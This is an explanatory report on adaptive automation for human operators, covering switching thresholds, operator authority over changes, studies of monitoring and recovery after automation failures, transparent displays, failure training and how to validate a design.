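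Suppose an operator working by hand has a workload ratio of 0.2 in quiet periods and 1.1 in busy ones. Fixed automation that removes 0.15 leaves 0.05 and 0.95, so the operator is nearly idle at some times and nearly overloaded at others. Adaptive automation that removes nothing in quiet periods and 0.4 in busy ones leaves 0.2 and 0.7. In practice, the system cannot measure exactly how busy the operator is, and switching levels adds work, but this invented example ignores both problems.

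### From a signal to a switch

An adaptive system repeatedly senses something about the operator or the situation, applies a rule, and changes who does what if the rule requires it. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven conference papers from a US Navy research programme on such systems. The papers discuss most of the signals in this table; operators' own ratings are another option.

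| What the system senses | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | If a hostile aircraft appears, start the defensive measures | Ignores how busy the pilot is |
| Performance | If the operator misses too many faults, change who does the monitoring | Reacts only after performance has dropped |
| Physiology | If heart rate rises above a limit, take over a task | Fear or movement can also raise heart rate |
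| Self-report | If the operator rates workload above 7 out of 10, offer help | Rating workload interrupts the work |
| A model of the tasks | If the current combination of tasks should overload a person, take one over | Covers only situations that the designers foresaw |

Designers can combine signals, for example by requiring both a drop in performance and a high heart rate. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared heart rate and performance as triggers. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) consider it not yet technically feasible to switch levels dependably using noisy physiological signals. Their report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, instead uses a model that gives each of 192 task combinations a workload score.

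Systems also differ in how much authority the operator has over changes in level. The papers in Morrison's report describe systems in which the pilot always has the final say, systems that act without the pilot's approval, and systems that do so only for noncritical functions. If the operator starts every change, researchers often call the automation "adaptable" rather than "adaptive."

As workload changes, a system can shift all or part of a task between the operator and the automation, or change only the task's form, as when a pilot gives a command by voice instead of by hand. Handing over only part of a task can increase workload, as it did in one of the Navy experiments when people shared a simple monitoring task with the automation. They still had to notice each signal, and also had to work out whether they or the automation should respond.

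### Why one threshold is not enough

The simplest rule is to switch help on when workload rises above a threshold and off when it falls below. Suppose that the threshold is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, that the operator's workload without help is steady at 80, and that help lowers it by 25. The system checks every ten seconds:

| Check | One threshold, at 70 | Two thresholds, at 70 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
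| 1 | 80, help goes on | 80, help goes on |
| 2 | 55, help goes off | 55, help stays on |
| 3 | 80, help goes on | 55, help stays on |
| 4 | 55, help goes off | 55, help stays on |

With one threshold, the system switches 360 times an hour although the job has not changed. The help lowers the workload reading that triggered it, so the system turns the help off, and the reading rises again.

With two thresholds, help goes on above the upper one and off only below the lower one. Household thermostats use the same method. The two thresholds must be far enough apart, however. If they were at 70 and 50, an operator with a workload of 73 would get help, drop to 48, lose the help and return to 73. To prevent this, the gap between the upper threshold $U$ and the lower threshold $L$ must be at least as large as the effect of the help:

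$$U - L \ge R - A$$

As before, $R$ is the work that automation removes and $A$ is the work it adds, so $R - A$ is 25 in the example. Measurement errors require a wider gap. If each reading can be off by up to 5 points, the gap has to be 35, because the reading that turns help on may be 5 too high and the next one 5 too low.

One drawback of a wide gap is that help lasts longer than necessary. With a lower threshold of 40, help continues until the operator's workload without it would be below 65. With a lower threshold of 20, it would continue until that workload was below 45, and the operator might spend much of a quiet period with automation meant for busy ones.

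Another solution is a minimum dwell time, during which the system can't switch again. A dwell time of two minutes would reduce the 360 switches an hour to 30. The dwell time slows the switching without removing the cause, and it can delay help. If work surges ten seconds after help switches off, the operator has to wait another 110 seconds. A designer could avoid this by applying the dwell time only to switching help off, so help can always start at once.

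### Ten minutes of manual work

The best-known experiment on adaptive automation tested one half of the idea, giving work back to the operator. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that temporarily returning a task to people made them better at monitoring the automation afterwards. An earlier conference paper in Morrison's report describes this work in detail.

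Eighteen people who weren't pilots did a simulated flight task in three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand throughout, while software monitored the engine gauges. The software sometimes missed a malfunction, and the participants were supposed to catch the ones it missed. In a previous experiment, people detected more than 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the engines by themselves but only about 32% when they were backing up the software.

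One group worked with the software throughout. A second group monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a third group, people got this manual period only if they had been missing too many malfunctions.

All three groups detected about 35% of the malfunctions before the manual period. In the ten minutes after it, the second and third groups detected about 60%, compared with about 30% for the group without one. This advantage shrank over the rest of the experiment, but in a follow-up with two manual periods, detection stayed above its original level. Experienced pilots also monitored better after a manual period, although they were already better than the other participants before it.

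The manual period worked about equally well whether everyone got it or only those who were performing poorly. This is weak evidence that a system can change levels on a fixed schedule without sensing anything, because the groups were small and probably got nearly the same treatment. According to another paper in the report, the third group got the manual period if their accuracy was below 57%. People were detecting about 35% on average, so most of that group must have qualified.

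The participants weren't underloaded either, since they had two other tasks to do by hand. The earlier experiment had found that people monitored the software worst when they had such tasks. The manual period probably helped by drawing their attention back to the engines and reminding them how the gauges behave. This is good evidence for occasional manual practice, even in a busy job. It doesn't show that a system can improve performance by tracking workload and responding to it, because nobody's workload triggered the change.

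### How much help, and for how long

Adaptive automation requires choosing both a level of automation and how much of the time to use it. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both in one experiment. Participants did a simulated control task and a secondary monitoring task. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level was on for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and participants worked manually for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these nine combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

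The level of automation mainly determined situation awareness and performance on the control task. Performance was best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels raised awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time under automation mainly affected reported workload and performance on the monitoring task. People monitored better when more of the control task was automated, presumably because they had more attention to spare.

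These results suggest that when operators need spare attention for another task, it may be better to automate for longer than to raise the level of automation. Level and timing also interact. The level with the best performance did not perform best at the cycle time with the best performance, so a designer can't find the best level and the best timing separately and then combine them.

As in the engine-monitoring experiment, switching followed a plan and not the operator's workload. A direct test of workload-based switching would need, besides fixed automation and manual control, a condition in which each person is paired with someone in the adaptive group. The partner's automation would switch at the same times, regardless of the partner's own workload. If the adaptive group did better, the advantage would have to come from timing the switches to each person's workload, since both groups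 would have the same amount of automation and the same number of switches.

### What a meta-analysis adds

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and reported that adaptive automation helps on every outcome for which there was enough data. The effects are given as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation and corrects for small samples. Positive values mean that adaptive automation did better.

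| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

These effects would be useful if we could rely on them. Johnson searched two databases and several journals for work published since 2000 and found 280 records. About 50 seemed relevant enough to read in full, and Johnson excluded about 15 of those because they lacked human data or sufficient statistics. That is a normal way to select studies, but the paper doesn't list the 35 that remained. Its bibliography has only 22 entries, including theoretical works, so most readers could not check the selection or repeat the calculation.

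Johnson planned to report how much the results varied between studies but gives no figures for this, and also doesn't say how many studies are behind each average. All three confidence intervals are exactly 0.50 wide, which is surprising because different sets of studies presumably measured each outcome. Johnson also cites Kaber and Endsley's experiment as evidence that intermediate levels improved performance, but performance in that experiment was best at the low level.

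A bigger problem is that studies qualified if they compared adaptive automation with either fixed automation or manual work. Suppose adaptive automation reduces workload by 0.8 compared with manual work but by only 0.2 compared with fixed automation. An even mix of the two comparisons would average 0.5, and most of that would be the benefit of having any automation at all. A designer therefore can't use Johnson's average to decide whether to replace a fixed system with an adaptive one.

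The meta-analysis provides little evidence about how well people recover by hand, because only two of its studies tested manual performance after automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. Johnson's results suggest that adaptive automation often helps while it is working, though how much is uncertain.

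### Who should decide when to switch

An operator who chooses when to change the level of automation knows that it has changed. But choosing is one more decision to make when time is short. In the scout-helicopter experiment, for example, several people had good reasons not to use the autopilot.

Vogl and colleagues tested who should have this authority in a study of 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each did four ten-minute sessions of a desktop task that combined tracking, monitoring lights, radio communication and managing fuel. When the modelled workload rose above an upper threshold, the system chose the task it expected would help most to automate. When it fell below a lower threshold, the system chose a task to return to the pilot. In two sessions the system only suggested each change and the pilot decided. In the other two it made the change itself, and the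 pilot couldn't overrule it.

The table combines their averages for sessions with and without an extra panel, which displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds.

| | Pilot decided | System decided |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation, 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Perception of current details, 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Communication score, 0 to 100 | 69 | 44 |
| NASA-TLX workload, 0 to 100 | 61 | 62 |

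The first three differences were statistically significant. The extra decision did not noticeably increase the workload that pilots reported. The pilots also spent less time checking the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater trust.

The better understanding score means less than it seems to, because one of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people remember this better if they made the choice themselves. Pilots who chose what to automate did worse on questions about current details, such as which lights were on. Their higher communication score may also have come just from handing that task over more often, since the automation scored about 80% on it.

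Vogl and colleagues also recommend hiding the extra panel in demanding phases, because they conclude that it increased workload and made events harder to anticipate. Their averages seem to contradict this. Pilots scored higher with the panel than without it on multitasking efficiency (0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.62 and 0.64) and on anticipating events (0.72 and 0.54, compared with 0.21 and 0.36). Designers should wait for a clarification or a replication before they remove information based on this experiment.

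The experiment compared two kinds of adaptive automation. It had no sessions with fixed automation or with none, so it doesn't show how adaptive automation compares with either. The automation also made small errors throughout but never broke down, so we don't know which pilots would have recovered better from a breakdown.

Preliminary results in Morrison's report also suggest that people do better when they control the switching. Hilburn and colleagues let people automate a tracking task for two minutes at a time. They then had the computer repeat one person's switches for someone else, so that both had switches at the same times. Performance suffered slightly under both arrangements, but less when people had chosen the switches.

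Giving operators the choice works less well if they are too tired to use it. In another experiment in the report, Harris, Hancock and Arthur gave eight students two 20-minute periods in which they could automate tracking whenever they liked. Average use fell from 280 seconds in the first period to 168 in the second, though the difference was not statistically significant. The average fuel error more than doubled. In the first period, the students with the largest fuel errors used the automation most, but in the second, when everyone was more fatigued, those with large errors rarely used it.

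A study of eight students is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests why a purely optional system could fail the people who need it most. Operators may experience automatic help as a reprimand if it reacts to their poor performance. Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which such help sometimes led to more workload, fatigue and anxiety than help triggered by events or chosen by operators.

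A reasonable compromise is for the system to suggest a specific change that the operator can accept with one action. Operators could also set some rules in advance, such as handing over routine radio calls whenever traffic passes a certain level. They would then be making the decision at a quieter time, as the anaesthetists did when they arranged their screens before an operation. The system would impose a change only when the operator doesn't respond and waiting would be dangerous.

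### Predicting a poor recovery

If the aim of keeping workload within a band is to help the operator recover well from a failure, a system could instead try to predict recovery directly and change the level of automation when the predicted recovery is poor.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, looked for signs that could predict how well people perform when they return to manual control. Participants directed simulated air traffic with automation that helped them detect conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close. Sometimes the automation failed to resolve a conflict, and they had to do it themselves. They periodically rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement.

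The analysis compared each person's ratings with that person's usual level. A workload rating of 6 is high for someone who usually gives a 4 and low for someone who usually gives an 8, and an adaptive system has to distinguish the two cases. People resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed when their workload or fatigue was above their usual level, and more when their trust was above its usual level.

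This result conflicts with the belief that operators are at risk when they have little to do. If people recover worse when they are busier than usual, giving them extra work to keep them alert could make recovery worse. One simple explanation is that a busy person has less time to notice and deal with a failure. Detection rates were also low in the engine-monitoring experiment, where people had plenty to do.

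The study doesn't show that underload is harmless. Directing traffic in an experiment may never be as quiet as hours of cruise at night, and people might recover badly at both extremes. If so, a study that covers only moderate and high workload would find only the harm at the high end. The workload ratings are also only correlated with how well people resolved the missed conflicts. Heavy traffic could have raised the ratings and, separately, made those conflicts harder to resolve.

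The results are also inconsistent with earlier ones, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge. In their previous experiment, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), people did a similar task:

| Above the person's usual level | Earlier experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | No effect | Fewer conflicts resolved |
| Fatigue | Faster response, among people with low average fatigue | Fewer conflicts resolved |
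| Trust | Slower response, among people with average or high trust | More conflicts resolved |

The two columns partly concern different things, since a person can respond more slowly and still resolve more conflicts. But a designer would need to know whether to raise or lower the level of automation. Rising trust would be a warning under a rule based on the earlier experiment but a good sign under one based on the later experiment. Until researchers can explain the difference, neither trust nor fatigue is a safe trigger for changing the level. High workload has somewhat better support as a warning, since one experiment supports it and another found no effect.

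### Switching is work too

Every change of level adds work. The operator has to notice it, stop or start doing something, and check that the automation has the right instructions. Suppose this takes ten seconds when help begins and ten when it ends, and the help saves 0.4 seconds of work per second. The help must then last more than 50 seconds to produce a net saving. Over two minutes, it saves 48 seconds of work and the two changes add 20, for a net saving of 28 seconds.

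Hilburn and colleagues' participants switched 3 to 10 times in each 20-minute session, and they performed worse when they switched more. This finding is preliminary, and people who were struggling may have asked for help more often. But it is a good reason to prefer a few long periods of help to many short ones. A different experiment in Morrison's report found no loss of manual performance when 24 people alternated between manual work and automation in ten-minute blocks, so switching isn't harmful at every pace.

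Even if help saves work overall, the ten seconds that the change takes in the example may come at the worst moment. The system could avoid this by starting the change before workload peaks, but Vogl and colleagues' model predicted only five seconds ahead. A flight plan or a traffic forecast might give several minutes' notice of a routine busy phase, but no notice of a sudden fault. Adaptive automation should therefore help more with predictable peaks than with unexpected ones.

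Switching also makes surprises more likely. If four tasks can each be manual or automated, there are 16 possible arrangements. An operator who looks away for a minute can't assume the arrangement is still the same, and may wait for the automation to do something that is now the operator's job. The crews who lost track of their flight computer's modes had this problem even when they had selected most of them themselves.

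A designer can reduce the number of arrangements by offering two or three fixed packages, such as "cruise" and "approach", instead of letting each task switch separately. Warnings before each change should also help. Both measures make the system follow workload less precisely, but that precision has little value if the operator doesn't know which tasks are automated.

### If the help fails at the peak

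Adaptive automation concentrates help in the busiest periods. If it is on for only the busiest 10% of the time, all its failures will happen in that 10%. An operator whose workload ratio is 1.1 without help and 0.7 with it returns to 1.1 when the help fails, and also has to take over the task. With a ratio above 1, the operator can't work through the backlog and has to drop something.

An operator who had worked by hand all along would also be overloaded, but would know the state of every task and might already have postponed the less urgent ones. An operator who had relied on automation may not know the state of each task and may have had no reason to postpone any. A storm that increases the workload could also disturb the automation's sensors, making a failure more likely at the peak than at other times.

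The reply to this objection is that the operator needs help at the peak, and withholding it has a certain cost. Suppose that the operator makes a serious mistake in 5% of peaks without help, in 1% when the help works, and in 30% when it fails. Help then reduces the number of serious mistakes as long as it fails in fewer than about 14% of peaks:

$$0.01(1-p) + 0.30\,p < 0.05$$

If failures led to serious mistakes 80% of the time, the limit would be about 5%. These rates are invented, but they show why the kind of help matters. In the 2025 air traffic experiment, people who had worked with a lower degree of automation were faster to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed. A system can give more help in a busy phase without taking over the most critical task at the highest level of automation. Taking over radio tuning and checklists may free enough time for a pilot to keep flying,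 and if that help fails, the aircraft is still under control.

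## Preparing the operator to recover, and testing that it works

A pilot who still flies the aircraft must notice when the automation handling other tasks fails, and be able to do those tasks. Designers and employers can make a successful takeover more likely without changing the level of automation, by shortening the steps involved or getting some of the work done beforehand.

### Displays that show what the automation is doing

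Pilots often find out late that the automation isn't doing what they expected. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and rarely from the displays of the automation's state. When crews notice this late, they may have too little time to recover.

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Such a display should help operators notice a failure and regain their understanding of the situation. If the failure is gradual, the display also has to show how close the automation is to its limits.

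Suppose a self-adjusting pump keeps a bleeding patient's blood pressure steady by raising the dose 1 unit a minute, from 4 units to a maximum of 10. The pressure looks normal for six minutes and then falls. If the monitor shows both the dose and its maximum, the doctor could see the trend after two minutes and have four more to find the bleeding before the pressure falls.

Boeing did the opposite with MCAS, an automatic function on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite e-mails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers meant it to work without pilots noticing. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* describes the crashes that followed as a catastrophic failure of transparency. The crashes show how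 dangerous hidden automation can be, but we need experiments to find out how much a better display helps.

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 such experiments and found a promising but uneven benefit for awareness and performance. Only five had people supervise automation and step in when necessary. In the others, people judged the automation's proposals or just watched it, so the evidence applies more to judging advice than to taking over.

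The most relevant results come from three studies with licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). When displays showed what individual automatic devices were doing, operators responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. In the third study, one automatic system started up the whole plant, and extra displays showed its activities. With these displays, operators noticed fewer deviations, and their workload didn't change. The separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, but the type of automation had also changed, so we can't be sure the displays were the cause.

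Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually helps people use advice more accurately, but in some experiments it made no difference or made people too ready to agree.

### Whether these displays add work

Transparent displays raised workload in only two of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, even though more information takes longer to read. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, the increase was mainly in physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

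In a later experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students made 200 decisions with the help of software that was right 75% of the time. When the display explained the software's reasoning, they decided faster and more accurately, and rated their workload lower.

The Army study of adaptive automation seems to contradict this, because Vogl and colleagues concluded that their extra panel raised workload. But the pilots' workload ratings support that conclusion no better than the performance averages did. Their NASA-TLX ratings averaged 61.0 with the panel and 61.4 without it, and their ratings during the task, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 5.3 with it and 5.2 without it. Neither difference was significant.

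Transparent displays therefore don't seem to raise workload in general, but a panel that is easy to read during cruise might still add workload during an approach.

Displaying the automation's confidence in its advice has been less useful. Half of the 131 students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this had no overall effect on their accuracy. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice about icing if they could see the system's current confidence, but many disagreed with the advice whenever confidence was low. A confidence rating can warn operators to check the advice, but they also need the information to check it.

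### Handing control back in steps

Woods and Sarter list a "late or bumpy" transfer of control among the factors that can help turn a small problem into an accident. A system could make the transfer smoother by handing back one function at a time.

In the earlier backlog example, an operator who lost the first five seconds of a takeover needed 20 more to catch up. Suppose this operator is a driver, and the 0.8 seconds of work per second consist of 0.3 for controlling speed and 0.5 for steering.

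If the car hands back speed control first, the same delay creates a backlog of 1.5 seconds instead of 4, and the driver clears it in about two seconds. The car then hands back the steering. If the driver needs another five seconds to get ready but keeps controlling the speed, the backlog is 2.5 seconds and takes 12.5 seconds to clear. The second delay would probably be shorter in practice because the driver is already watching the road.

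Keeping part of the automation on for a smoother transfer works only if that part is still reliable. On Flight 447, it could have meant letting the automation act on false airspeed readings.

Handing over in steps also takes time, which a driver doesn't have if the car detects an obstacle two seconds ahead. The operator also shares the job with the automation for a while, so each step needs a clear signal of who is doing what. Otherwise, the driver may assume the car is still steering. An experiment would be needed to find out whether the benefit of a smaller backlog outweighs the added risk of confusion.

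### Doing the set-up work early

Operators can also reduce the work of a busy phase by doing some of it in advance. In the earlier example of a runway change, 3 minutes of reprogramming and checking brought the workload ratio in the approach to 0.90. If the crew had entered the other runway during cruise, so that switching to it and checking the result took 1 minute, the ratio would be 0.50.

This preparation is wasted if the controller assigns the crew a third runway, so an airline could use its records to find the most common changes at each airport. Designers can help by letting the crew store a complete second plan and compare it with the first before activating it.

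Preparing for likely changes may also help with underload. Young recommends giving underloaded operators extra tasks related to their main one, such as having a driver comment aloud on the traffic. Planning for a different runway is a task of this kind, because it makes the crew think about where they are and what could happen next.

### Training with failures

An operator who has never seen the automation fail may not look for a failure. Letting operators experience a failure seems to work better than warning them that one can happen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system using software that raised an alarm for each fault and diagnosed it.

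All the students heard that the software could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of them also experienced two faults for which it gave no alarm. In the test, the software worked correctly for the first nine faults and missed the tenth. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Share of students who made the error | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
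|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training made a large difference at the first missed alarm but almost none at the second, because by then the other group had also experienced a failure. Training is still worthwhile, since in many jobs the first failure may be the only one in years.

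But the training did not help with the wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. People who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the software reported no fault. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed rather than the whole system, so training should include failures of every important function.

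It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a wrong diagnosis at the end of a session. Half of the students had already received one at the beginning, and 5% of them followed the wrong advice at the end, compared with 20% of those who had not.

The difference was largest when the critical failure came after only five correct diagnoses. Of the students who had not experienced an early failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice, compared with none of the 22 who had. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 3 and 2. With so few errors, the smaller difference after 20 could be chance, but it leaves open whether a failure in training would still protect an operator after months of reliable service. The students who had experienced an early failure did check slightly more of the relevant readings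 throughout the two-hour session, 97% compared with 92%.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a decision aid even when it is wrong. Some trained students in the experiments still made errors, which is consistent with the review's conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". But the experiments also suggest that training can make particular errors less common, at least for a while.

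### Practising by hand

Noticing a failure helps little if the operator can't do the job manually. According to Young, accident investigations have led to recommendations that operators of highly automated systems periodically take manual control. The best experimental support comes from findings that people monitored the automation better after brief scheduled returns to manual work. However, that result concerns attention and doesn't show how often professionals have to practise to keep a skill.

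What people practise matters as much as how often. A pilot who hand-flies an approach in clear weather with every instrument working practises manual control but gets little practice at diagnosing faults. Flight 447's copilots needed both skills. Training should therefore have operators practise both diagnosis and control in the conditions where the automation is likely to fail.

Operators who practise during real operations give up the benefit of the automation while they do so. In the earlier example of expected losses, the routine loss was 10 with low automation and 4 with high automation. If an operator works at the low level in 5% of uses to stay in practice, the average routine loss rises by 0.3. If the automation fails in 1% of uses, the practice offsets this increase by reducing the loss in a failure by 30, from 400 to 370. If it fails in 0.1% of uses, the practice would have to reduce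 the loss in a failure by 300. Simulators are therefore especially useful for rare failures, since operators can practise in them without making real operations less efficient or safe.

Simulator time is expensive too. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to learn than airlines had for training. Some airlines taught a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. When training methods improved, economic pressure led companies to shorten training rather than raise the standard.

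Young objects to relying on training because it makes front-line staff responsible for a problem that designers created. He would prefer that designers prevent underload, and even suggests that it might be better to wait for full automation than to introduce automation in stages. But many workplaces already have partial automation, so their operators need preparation now.

### How to test a design

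A design can include all these measures and still leave the operator with too much to do. Nuclear control rooms provide a precedent for testing this. As the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) explains, integrated system validation uses performance-based tests to judge the integrated system's design, including its hardware and software. A test for the routine-failure trade-off could work like this:

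1. Recruit operators who already know the job, and compare manual work with at least two degrees of automation.
2. Run separate trials for a busy phase with working automation, a failure of the automation, and a fault in the process while the automation keeps working. Start each with a long routine period.
3. Measure workload, situation awareness and performance in each phase. Report the highest workload as well as the average.
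4. Analyse each operator's first automation failure separately from any later ones.
5. Before the test, decide what results would be unacceptable, and state how likely the test is to detect them.

Testing with trained operators is important because students may lack both the skills that help professionals recover and the habits professionals form over years with reliable automation. Of the 17 transparency experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used people without expertise in the task.

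The table shows invented results for three one-hour trials. Each has 55 minutes of routine work followed by a five-minute event. The numbers are workload ratios, and a ratio above 1 means the operator has more work than time to do it. In the failure trial, the manual group faces the same situation but has been working by hand all along.

| | Manual | Lower degree of automation | Higher degree of automation |
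|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Busy phase, automation working | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| After the automation fails | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| After a process fault, automation working | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average over all three hours | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Highest five minutes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

If the company only requires average workload to be lower than with manual work, both automated designs pass, and the more automated one looks better. If it also requires that workload not exceed 1 in any five-minute period, the more automated design fails twice. That design would still have come out best in a test that relied on a process fault, as the nuclear simulator study did, so the trials have to be separate.

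Even five minutes can be too long to average over. The lower degree's 0.95 after a failure could be the average of one minute at 1.35 and four at 0.85. The intervals should be no longer than the time in which a delay could do harm. Vogl and colleagues asked pilots for a rating every 30 seconds and gave them 10 seconds to answer. These prompts add a little work at the worst moment, but they do so in every condition. Researchers should also report missed prompts, because an operator may be too busy to answer, and leaving those moments out would make the peak look lower.

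The first failure is the hardest part of the test, because each operator can have only one. Researchers can compare the busy phase at different degrees of automation within the same person, but they need a separate group for each degree to compare first failures. How many people they need depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual .05 level, the approximate numbers are:

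| Share who fail to recover | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 80% compared with 20% | 10 |
| 50% compared with 20% | 39 |
| 20% compared with 5% | 76 |

The student groups differed in how many missed an alarm by about as much as the first row shows, so a small experiment could detect the effect. Differences between two well-designed control rooms are probably smaller, and few companies can spare 76 trained operators for each design. Researchers can learn more from a small group by measuring how long recovery takes or how far the process drifts, instead of only whether the operator recovers.

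If a company can test only eight crews, it should report how uncertain the result is. Even if 31% of crews using a design would fail to recover from their first failure, all eight tested crews would still recover about one time in twenty.
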